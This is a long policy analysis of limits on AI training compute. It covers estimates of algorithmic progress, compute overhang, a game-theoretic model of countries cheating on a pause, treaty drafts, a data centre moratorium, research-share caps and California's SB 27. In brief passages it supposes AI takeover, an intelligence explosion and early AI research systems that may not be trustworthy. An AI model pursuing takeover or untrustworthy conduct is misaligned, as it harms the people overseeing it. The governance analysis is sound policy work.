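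The best-known estimate of g is about 3, from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that developers needed half as much pre-training compute to match a given performance after each 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval running from 4.5 months to 14.3. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

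If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take about 10^24 in two years and 10^22 in a little over six. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors looking for a given capability would therefore have to watch smaller and smaller sites.

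Several newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly compared models that matched older ones with less compute. It found that the compute needed fell by a median of about 10× a year, but individual cases ranged from 2× to 400×, and the paper calls the method unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 and got 16× or 60×, depending on how it combined the results. Its overall forecast for the next year was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, now guesses 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 3.5×.

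| Estimate | Yearly fall in FLOP needed | Time from 10^25 to 10^24 | Time from 10^25 to 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 1.8 years | 5.5 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 1 year | 3 years |
| MIRI, overall expectation | 20× | 9 months | 2.3 years |
| MIRI, highest estimate | 60× | 7 months | 1.7 years |

The estimates differ so much partly because developers rarely publish their training compute, which leaves few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply that the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year, which is implausible. The higher estimates also include some gains from post-training, which the 2024 study left out.

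Much of this progress is catch-up, in which developers match something that a larger model can already do. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to catch up. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of its parent model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. But distillation does not by itself take a developer beyond the best existing model. If a ban left today's largest models in use, progress below the limit could therefore be very fast until new models caught up with them, and slower afterwards.

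### Whether the limit would slow this progress

If algorithmic progress depends on large training runs, a limit would slow it and g would be lower during a pause. The best evidence for this is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which found that some inventions help large models much more than small ones. The largest gain came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the Transformer that language models use today. According to Epoch AI, the switch cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A good part of the measured progress may therefore have come from applying a few inventions at ever larger scale, which a limit on run size would stop.

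The experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, though, and the paper extrapolated from there to 10^23. A developer working at 10^25 FLOP would also keep the benefits of scale that it already had. In the year before Ho wrote, models improved without much growth in training compute, and Ho attributes the improvement mainly to better data.

Most new methods can be discovered without large training runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used in the experiments that introduced each one. The original Transformer experiments took 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, and a quarter of the innovations took almost none. About half would have been possible even under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or under a cap of eight H100s.

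Barnett counted only published experiments, so his figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. The compute requirements are also growing about 2.5× a year. If that continues, the median innovation that needs substantial compute will take 10^24 FLOP by 2028. That total covers a whole set of experiments, but it is only a tenth of what a 10^25 limit would allow for a single run.

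Whitfill and colleagues have a more optimistic theory for supporters of a limit. They model an AI's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve in proportion to the growth of computing for experiments:

growth of horizon = a × (growth of training compute + b × growth of experiment compute)

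Here a and b are constants. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast. But a limit on run size would freeze only the first term, and companies could keep expanding their experiments. Suppose training compute had been growing 4× a year and algorithms had been improving 3.5× a year. Effective compute, which adjusts for better methods, would then have grown 14× a year. With run size frozen, it would still grow 3.5× a year, a little under half as fast on a logarithmic scale.

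The theory assumes that progress is limited by experiments rather than researchers. If AI systems could do the research, and clever ideas could replace large experiments, progress might speed up during a pause. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tested whether research labour can substitute for compute and found opposite results with two models. Labour and compute were strong substitutes in the baseline model, but in the second, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra labour was of little use without extra compute. A limit would probably slow algorithmic progress, but there is little reason to expect progress to stop.

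### Cheaper chips and the dollar limit

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* found that the performance of newly sold AI chips per dollar rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after adjusting for inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. In ordinary dollars the rate was 45%, and this is the one that matters for a limit written as $100 million. If rents follow, a limit that buys 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP today will after t years buy:

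7.2 × 10^25 × 1.45^t

The next table combines this with algorithmic progress of 3× a year. The "effective" columns give the FLOP that a developer would need to train an equally capable model with today's methods.

| Years from now | 10^25 limit, effective FLOP | $100 million limit, actual FLOP | $100 million limit, effective FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^27 |
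| 5 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^29 |

In effective terms, the FLOP limit loosens by a factor of 3 each year and the dollar limit by a factor of about 4.4. Linking the dollar limit to inflation, as California's Senate Bill 1047 would have done, makes it loosen slightly faster.

Prices fall unevenly. Performance per dollar barely improved from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures use purchase prices, and rents can move differently. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the industry expected H100 rents to drop considerably once Blackwell arrived, but demand held firm in late 2025 and often strengthened. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* instead describes a sudden surplus. If rents rose from $2 to $3 an hour, a $100 million limit would allow a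 third less computing, for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Chips that accumulate during a pause

A limit on the size of each run leaves companies free to buy as many chips as they like, and they have good reason to buy more because they need chips to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that new global AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per H100 equivalent, those chips could complete about 2,500 runs of 10^25 FLOP in a year.

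This leads to a common objection that pauses create a "compute overhang", a growing gap between the largest training run that is legal and the largest that is possible. If the stock of chips doubled every nine months through a three-year pause, it would grow 16-fold. Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. With 16 times as many chips, a developer could use 8 × 10^27 FLOP in the same time, which is 800 times the limit. Developers could jump straight to that size when the limit ended, whereas without a pause they would probably have reached it in several steps and could have studied the models along the way. Anyone who broke the limit before it ended would also gain a large lead over everyone who obeyed it.

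Supporters of a pause reply that a government could raise the limit in steps and require tests at each, instead of lifting it all at once. They also argue that chip sales might grow more slowly if nobody could use the chips for large training runs, although customer demand would sustain some of the growth. Scaling up is also difficult, so developers who had not trained a large model for three years might need some time to relearn how. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that lots of new methods "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

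None of these replies deals with a developer who breaks the limit in secret. One participant in a 2023 online discussion of a rising limit answered that stopping such defectors might still be easier than making advanced AI safe on a very short schedule. Whether it would be easier depends on how good the monitoring is. A freeze on chip production would address the overhang more directly, but it is a much stronger measure than a limit on runs.

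### Gan's model of how long a pause can last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how growing computing power affects an agreement between two rival countries. In its scenario, a leader and a follower six months behind both stop capability research for 36 months, when AI can automate machine learning engineering. If the follower cheated at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up, because at first it learns mostly from the leader's work and this help fades as the gap closes. But both countries' computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so later cheating works faster. If the follower began cheating after a year, it could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7, even though neither country's AI would have visibly improved before then.

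The leader has to discover the cheating within this window and restart its own programme. Monitoring that makes m findings a month, on average, will catch a cheat within w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if they race, and 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it. A cheat who is caught gets the racing payoff, so complying is worthwhile if:

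2.5 ≥ 1.0 + (3.2 − 1.0) × e^(−mw), or m ≥ 0.383 / w

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, and pausing instead of racing raises it by 1.5, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. Monitoring within that limit can deter cheating only if w is at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level at month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would reduce each country's payoff by more than the agreement adds.

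| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never holds |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Restarting takes two months after a finding | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | never holds |

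Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both countries. Based on a separate simulation, Gan assumes that it cuts the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. Unlike the other dates, month 31.8 marks the point when the model no longer applies, because too little of the 36-month pause remains for a cheating country to catch up before it ends.

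Month 18.9 is an illustration of how an agreement can expire rather than a forecast, because the dates depend heavily on chosen inputs. Gan says that no evidence guides some of the payoffs, and takes the follower's lag and catch-up time from a published scenario. The example also assumes that inspectors' findings are always true, that the leader can restart at once, and that a cheating leader would need 12 months to gain a decisive advantage, however much computing power grows. It treats the follower's overtaking as decisive, although in the simulation the leader would restart on schedule and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

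In the model, computing power doubles in less than the nine months that Epoch AI reports for new capacity, and slower growth would move the date later. But both countries stop all capability research, while a limit on run size would let them keep improving their algorithms with runs below the limit. A country that cheated could then start with better algorithms as well as more chips, which would move the date earlier.

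The model is also relevant to the overhang argument, because developers restart after the pause with all the chips they have accumulated. Even so, a 24-month pause with safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe in the model from 80% to 7%. This result assumes that whichever country finishes first removes the danger from the other, perhaps by a defensive intervention. If both countries continue until they finish, the pause cuts the probability only from 99% to 79%.

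### Raising the limit on a schedule, or asking experts

One response to the overhang is to let the limit rise. Nardo (2023), in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, proposes that the largest training run should grow by no more than 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or 58%, until 2050. The largest runs were growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year at the time. Starting from 10^24 FLOP in 2022, the limit is:

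log₁₀(limit) = 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)

Nardo's proposed limit would be 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026, 10^25 in 2027 and 10^26 in 2032. Nardo based it on a date in the past so that nobody could get a looser limit by delaying the negotiations. By Nardo's estimate of GPT-4's compute, the limit would not have allowed its training until March 2029. One commenter thought that a limit below existing models would be hard to get adopted, since everyone without their own GPT-4-level model would have to accept second-class status for years.

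A schedule like this reduces the overhang but does not remove it. If the stock of chips grows 2.5× a year and the limit grows 1.58×, the ratio of the stock to the limit still grows about 1.6× a year. If the limit counts actual FLOP, raising it also worsens the problem of algorithmic progress, because at g = 3 the effective compute allowed grows 4.7× a year instead of 3×.

Nardo suggests avoiding this by counting an "effective training footprint", which multiplies a run's FLOP by the savings from any major algorithmic innovation it uses. With that adjustment, the rising limit falls when measured in actual FLOP. If g is 3× a year, the limit would shrink by almost half annually, and the 2027 limit of 10^25 would allow only about 4 × 10^22 actual FLOP. If g is 10× a year, the 2027 limit would allow 10^20. The estimate of g therefore matters far more than the limit's 58% annual growth. Savings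 from better data, rather than from one identifiable innovation, would be easy to miss.

The expert panel that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would keep revising the limit based on broad capability tests, so it would not have to choose a rate decades ahead. A commenter on Nardo's proposal similarly suggested adjusting a compute limit using a "basket" of benchmarks, much as economists use a basket of goods to measure inflation. This would capture gains from data as well as algorithms, as long as developers did not train their models specifically for the tests or hide how efficient their methods had become.

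Suppose the panel believes that a dangerous capability takes C FLOP today and that the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year. If the panel won't meet again for t years, it has to set the limit at C/g^t to stay safe until then. With annual meetings and a danger at 10^25 FLOP, the limit should be 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if g is 3, 10^24 if g is 10 and 5 × 10^23 if g is 20. Meeting every six months would raise the limit to 3.2 × 10^24 when g is 10. The European Commission has been slow to update its own threshold, which suggests that it would be wise to plan for longer gaps.

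The panel also can't safely wait for a test to show that a model below the limit is dangerous. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that it is extremely hard to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model, and that a few chips can run a model that took thousands to train. Lowering the limit afterwards would stop others from training a similar model from scratch, but the first one would still exist. Barnett expects that governments wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would also have to restrict some AI research, because otherwise the limit would have to keep falling until it covered computers too small and numerous to monitor.

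## Proposals that lower the limit or reduce available compute

A fixed limit on training runs becomes less effective as training methods improve, and it doesn't stop companies from buying more chips. Stronger proposals would lower the limit, restrict the supply of chips, or cap the share of a company's computing that goes into building better AI. Few would reduce these quantities every year. Most would freeze them or start them at a low level, and leave later changes to officials.

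### Yudkowsky's falling limit

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023), who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the six-month pause proposed in the open letter of March 2023 was far too short, because making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years. The article called for a worldwide ceiling on the computing power that anyone, including governments and militaries, may use to train an AI. Governments would then "move it downward over the coming years" to compensate for better training methods.

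This is a true falling limit, but the article gives no starting number or rate. Its purpose implies a rate, because keeping a given capability out of reach requires the limit to fall as fast as the compute needed for that capability. If that compute falls 3× a year, the limit has to fall by two-thirds a year, and if it falls 10×, by nine-tenths. If a government assumed 3× when the true rate was 10×, effective compute under the limit could grow 3.3× a year, about as fast as under a fixed limit when the true rate is 3×.

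Yudkowsky would also reduce the supply of usable chips by shutting down all large clusters and tracking every AI chip sold. He considers one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology, without text from the internet and not to the level of talking or planning, but he would drop it if it complicated the rule. Under his proposal, countries would have to be willing to enforce the ban by destroying a rogue data centre in an airstrike, and to accept some risk of nuclear war.

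In an online discussion of the article, one reader put the risk of ruin from AI at about 1% and feared that a ban would delay longer lifespans, causing hundreds of millions of avoidable deaths. Another estimated that ageing kills between 1.9 and 3.8 billion people in 30 years, and argued that anyone who expects superhuman AI to cure ageing would see the ban as mass killing. A third replied that even a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting people not yet born.

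The ageing estimate depends on the strong assumption that AI would save most of those people if nobody stopped it. But the objection does point to a real difference between a short pause and a ban of several decades. A short pause would only delay AI's benefits for nearly everyone, while many people alive today would die before a 30-year ban ended.

### Two treaties that start at 10^24 FLOP

Later in 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty that would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21, whose developers would have to show that they followed safety rules. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the higher threshold. The draft acknowledges that dangerous AI will take less computing over time, which suggests the limit should fall, but it does not commit the parties to lowering either threshold. A future international agency could lift the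 ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

The Miotti-Wasil treaty would prohibit possessing and using systems above the threshold as well as developing them, so people would lose access to GPT-4 and almost every leading model since. It defines FLOP as operations in a 32-bit number format, but developers now do most of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, and on a literal reading those operations would not count.

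The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, but it lets people keep using older models and post-train them with up to 10^23 FLOP. It counts total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be legal but closely supervised. Before starting one, a developer would have to submit its training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and give officials supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model and halt the run. *Article IV*, an earlier version of these rules published online, counted 30 days without a reply as approval. The later draft drops that provision, so either country could block a run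 by not replying.

This treaty sets a low initial limit and no schedule for lowering it. The head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. The council's initial members, the United States and China, each have a veto, so either could restore the old limit by blocking approval.

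Scher and colleagues rely on research restrictions to make up for this, and if the restrictions worked, the limit would not need to fall. Their treaty would restrict research into making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train and into training methods that could work outside monitored sites, as well as the development of better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or new materials, would stay legal.

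Without such restrictions, better methods would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps, citing an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress. Annual reductions set in advance could not keep up with a jump of that size.

### Why 10^24

MIRI chose its limit to allow the most advanced AI that is safe enough, so the limit can be too low as well as too high. But nobody knows, it says, how much computing it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research on its own. It adds that scaling laws are little help, because they predict a model's error in predicting text, and someone must then connect that error to real-world abilities. They also assume that methods and data stay the same.

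Existing models may also be close to some dangerous abilities. When MIRI wrote, AI companies had begun saying they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Finally, MIRI argues that great uncertainty calls for caution, comparing the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

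MIRI calls the result a gamble. The world would be betting that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods and data available when the treaty begins, and that later illicit research does not make 10^22 FLOP enough. The second bet matters because runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval.

The longer the treaty takes to arrive, the more capable the models that MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow, because training methods keep improving. MIRI imagined a delay of one to two years. If methods became 3× more efficient each year, after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP would be as good as one of 9 × 10^24 with the methods available at the start. At 10× a year, it would be as good as one of 10^26. Models trained near the limit are already closer to the frontier than the FLOP figure suggests. DeepSeek-V3.2 nearly matched Grok 4 with only about four times the compute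 that MIRI's limit allows.

People with other goals might choose a different limit. Someone worried mainly about job losses might want no model ever to surpass today's best, since even a small improvement could put people out of work. MIRI would accept better models if they were well short of superintelligence. It recommends staying below today's frontier only because it does not know how much improvement would be too much.

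### What the 10^24 treaty would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse a system that concentrates chips in monitored sites and tracks researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because an aligned superintelligence built by a private company could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in existence. This argument is less persuasive to people who think superintelligence is decades away, since they would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a distant danger.

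Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, but could extend to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a 2023 essay, objects instead that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is almost inseparable from work that makes them more capable. One of its examples is training a model on text written by a larger model, which can remove objectionable content from the training data and also produces an efficient assistant. If so, a ban on capabilities research would also stall alignment research.

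The treaty would still let safety researchers study existing models and post-train them with up to 10^23 FLOP, and the technical body could exempt safety evaluations from the limits. But researchers could not study how more capable models fail, because nobody would be allowed to build them. Some companies hope to have AI do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues consider that an irresponsible gamble, because the early systems might be too weak to solve the problem or might not be trustworthy.

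### Tracking chips without reducing them

The same treaty strictly regulates where AI chips are kept and how they are used, but only loosely regulates how many exist. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025) in a declared site open to inspectors. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Smaller clusters might have to move into bigger facilities, with the owners using them remotely.

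Countries would update their registers of these clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay in the register until officials certified their destruction. Factories could continue to make AI chips only if inspectors could track the output.

The total supply would therefore keep growing under the basic rules. The Executive Council could impose an annual cap on production, but the cap would still let companies replace old chips and expand modestly for approved uses. Without the cap, the compute overhang would remain, and a country that decided to break the rules would have more chips available each year.

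The supply of usable chips might still fall sharply at the start. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify, and the tools for verifying use remotely are immature. Scher and colleagues think the best on-chip monitoring would take another two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need continuous access to the sites, so a shortage of inspectors could leave many chips idle.

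Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and decommissioning chip factories. A country that then broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They decided that the extra time was not clearly worth losing existing AI services, provided that inspectors could verify how people used the chips. Readers who doubt that inspectors could do this have reason to prefer the harsher rule.

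### The data centre moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which he proposed with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in March 2026, would stop companies from building new AI data centres or upgrading existing ones in the United States. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", and any site above 20 megawatts whose power supply or liquid cooling suits dense racks of chips. A 20-megawatt site could power roughly 20,000 H100-equivalents, at about 1 kilowatt each, and complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks.

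The moratorium would freeze capacity at its current level but would not limit training runs. The 946-megawatt Colossus 2 could continue to operate. At the usual speed of 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per H100-equivalent, it could perform about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, enough for 24 runs the size of Grok 4. Capacity might slowly shrink if the ban on upgrades prevented owners from replacing worn-out chips, but the bill does not define "upgrading".

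The freeze would last until Congress passed a set of laws and expressly ended it. The laws would have to require government review of AI products before release, protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, and let nearby communities reject those data centres. These conditions might attract a broad coalition, but most have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Even the review before release might miss a model that a company trains and uses only internally.

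The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI to countries without comparable laws. The ban would make it harder for American companies to build abroad instead, though it would not stop foreign companies from using chips made elsewhere.

People who use AI services would bear much of the burden, because demand could grow while capacity stayed the same. The effect on AI research is harder to predict. Scarcity would raise the price of compute, encouraging companies to sell more of it to customers. But a company that put winning the race ahead of current revenue might instead give more to its researchers.

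### Capping the share of computing used for research

A research share limit would cap the fraction of a company's computing that may go into developing more capable AI, whatever the size of each run. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, developed several versions during 2026 as part of a wider discussion about "pacing", or deliberately slowing, AI development. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on pacing.

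*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) began in August with some tentative options. The simplest was a temporary pause in which companies used all their compute to serve customers. Another would reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish the code and results from the safety portion, with few exceptions. A company that secretly used the safety portion to build better AI would therefore have to share its discoveries with competitors, so auditors would not have to judge what counted as safety research.

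They also proposed a deployment lag, which would let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Their preferred long-term rule would cap risk, as judged by outside assessors, at a level such as 1% existential risk per month. That compounds to about 11% over a year, more than the 10% chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable.

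By November, the group had a more concrete plan. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates it with a company that uses about 66% of its computing to improve AI capabilities. The company would cut this to 20% and raise the share for customers from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a rapid feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

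They say the year gained from a research share limit is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to put a more durable policy in place, and MIRI's treaty is one of the two policies they suggest.

The cap covers experiments, the creation and filtering of training data, the training of more capable models, and any internal use of AI that supports this work. The computing used to generate answers for customers also counts if the company later trains on those answers. Limits on training runs can leave this computing out.

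The share would fall once and then stay at the cap, but the amount of computing behind it could keep growing. Suppose a company cuts its research share from 66% to 15% while its total computing doubles every nine months. Its research computing will return to the original level after:

9 × log₂(66 / 15) ≈ 19 months

To prevent this, the cap would have to keep falling or apply to an absolute amount of computing. A share limit also still allows very large runs. A company with only the 946,000 H100-equivalents of Colossus 2 could train a model the size of Grok 4 in about 102 days by putting its entire 15% into one run. At 66%, the same run would take 23 days.

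*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that almost any rule short of switching off the chips needs such reports, because a company could otherwise do prohibited work on unmonitored chips.

Dean and Larsen concede on the proposal's website that the basic reporting method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%.

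*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026) rates caps about as good as lags or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag has more effect in the long term, once AI systems do most of the research. Lifland and Dean would ideally use both.

### California's SB 27

California state senator Josh Becker introduced Senate Bill 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. From 1 April 2027, the bill would limit the percentage of their computing that the largest developers could use for frontier AI research. They would also have to wait for a set period after a model's last training update before using it to automate that research. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27*.

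The bill covers a developer if it has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research, including staff, in the past 12 months. The cap and the lag apply only to models above the same 10^25 FLOP threshold. The bill does not limit the size of a training run, so a covered developer could train a model with 10^27 FLOP if it stayed within its research share. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would not count toward that share.

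Lifland and colleagues consider this exemption for smaller models one of the bill's two main weaknesses and recommend removing or revising it. Companies could do their AI research with new models just under 10^25 FLOP, which may already be better than the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is just under the threshold and was about ten months behind the best model, supports this concern. Under a nine-month lag, it would have been only slightly worse than the best larger model companies could use.

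Their other main concern is that the bill may slow AI development too little and too late. Their median forecasts for when an AI will outperform the best human AI researchers range from May 2027 to later that year. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January. That would leave lawmakers less than three months to pass the bill before the cap was due to start.

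Enforcement also looks weak at first. Independent checks on the companies' reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Each developer could choose how to measure its compute, which favours those with a wide mix of chips. Start-ups could use the big developers' models for AI research without counting towards the cap, and their discoveries might then reach those developers.

Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that under SB 27, the state's Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps on computing power every quarter. The bill does not specify whether the caps should fall. From July 2027, the office could also restrict the pace of AI progress in other ways or set a minimum share for safety work. SB 27 is therefore more flexible than a fixed limit, but its strictness would depend on the officials in charge.

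Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorsed the bill despite expecting serious objections to its main provisions. Mowshowitz would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, fearing it would be implemented poorly or too aggressively, but now thinks AI could begin improving itself within a year. An OpenAI employee quoted in the same commentary supported other parts of the bill but worried about using fractional caps. A companion bill, AB 1, would lower the threshold for California's existing safety rules from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, but that threshold triggers oversight rather than limiting training. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the wider package would also place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

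Congress could override much of this. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft that would block state laws on AI model development for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it.

### Would slowing down let China catch up?

A limit in one country invites the objection that its rivals will catch up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing as China, and that this matters more than a lead of a few months. If American companies cut their research share to 15% while Chinese companies kept theirs at 66%, the American total would still be about twice as large:

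(9 × 15%) / (1 × 66%) ≈ 2

This comparison is rough because it treats each country's computing as a single pool. Parrack considers the possibility that China could pool its computing when the United States could not, which would narrow the gap. The answer also depends on export controls continuing to work. Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal.

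Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, is more sympathetic to adjusting the speed of AI development than to stopping it. Leicht thinks that halting progress and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder, but warns that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice and that many of the mechanisms for it have flaws. Leicht thinks governments will probably try pacing anyway, and may choose a bad version if nobody has worked out a better one.

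### The seven cases again

A fixed limit of 10^25 FLOP would stop the new frontier model but allow a new model the size of DeepSeek-R1. The next table applies three of the stronger rules to the same seven cases. It leaves out the data centre moratorium, which would allow all seven on existing chips.

| Case | Treaty with a 10^24 limit | 15% research share limit | SB 27 as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
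| New frontier model, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | banned | allowed within the share | allowed within the share |
| New model the size of DeepSeek-R1, 4 × 10^24 FLOP | banned | allowed within the share | exempt from the cap |
| Post-training of an existing frontier model, 10^24 FLOP | banned | allowed within the share | allowed within the share |
| Using existing models | allowed, except for restricted research | no limit for customers; AI research counts | no limit for customers; AI research has to wait and then counts |
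| Small model trained on a large model's outputs, about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total | needs approval, or banned if writing the text counts | allowed within the share | small model exempt from the cap |
| Specialised scientific model, 2 × 10^25 FLOP | banned unless officials exempt it | probably does not count | depends on whether it is a foundation model |
| New model using much better methods, 9 × 10^24 FLOP | banned | allowed within the share | exempt from the cap |

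The treaty is the only one of the three proposals that bans particular runs, and it bans most of them. It is also the only one that deals well with better training methods. A developer could shrink the last run to 9 × 10^23 FLOP, but the run would still need approval, and inspectors would reject methods not on the approved list. Nobody would check runs below 10^22 FLOP.

The small model's own training is under the treaty's limit, but the total would exceed it if the compute used for the large model's writing counted. That compute probably would not count under the definition of training that Scher and colleagues use.

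The treaty would let officials approve a run above 10^24 FLOP for the scientific model if they judged the run safe. Yudkowsky's possible exception covers only biology and biotechnology, so a model of materials would not qualify. A research share limit would interfere less with such models because it targets work that makes AI more capable in general. But a company might describe general research as scientific to avoid the limit, so auditors would need to see the work itself.

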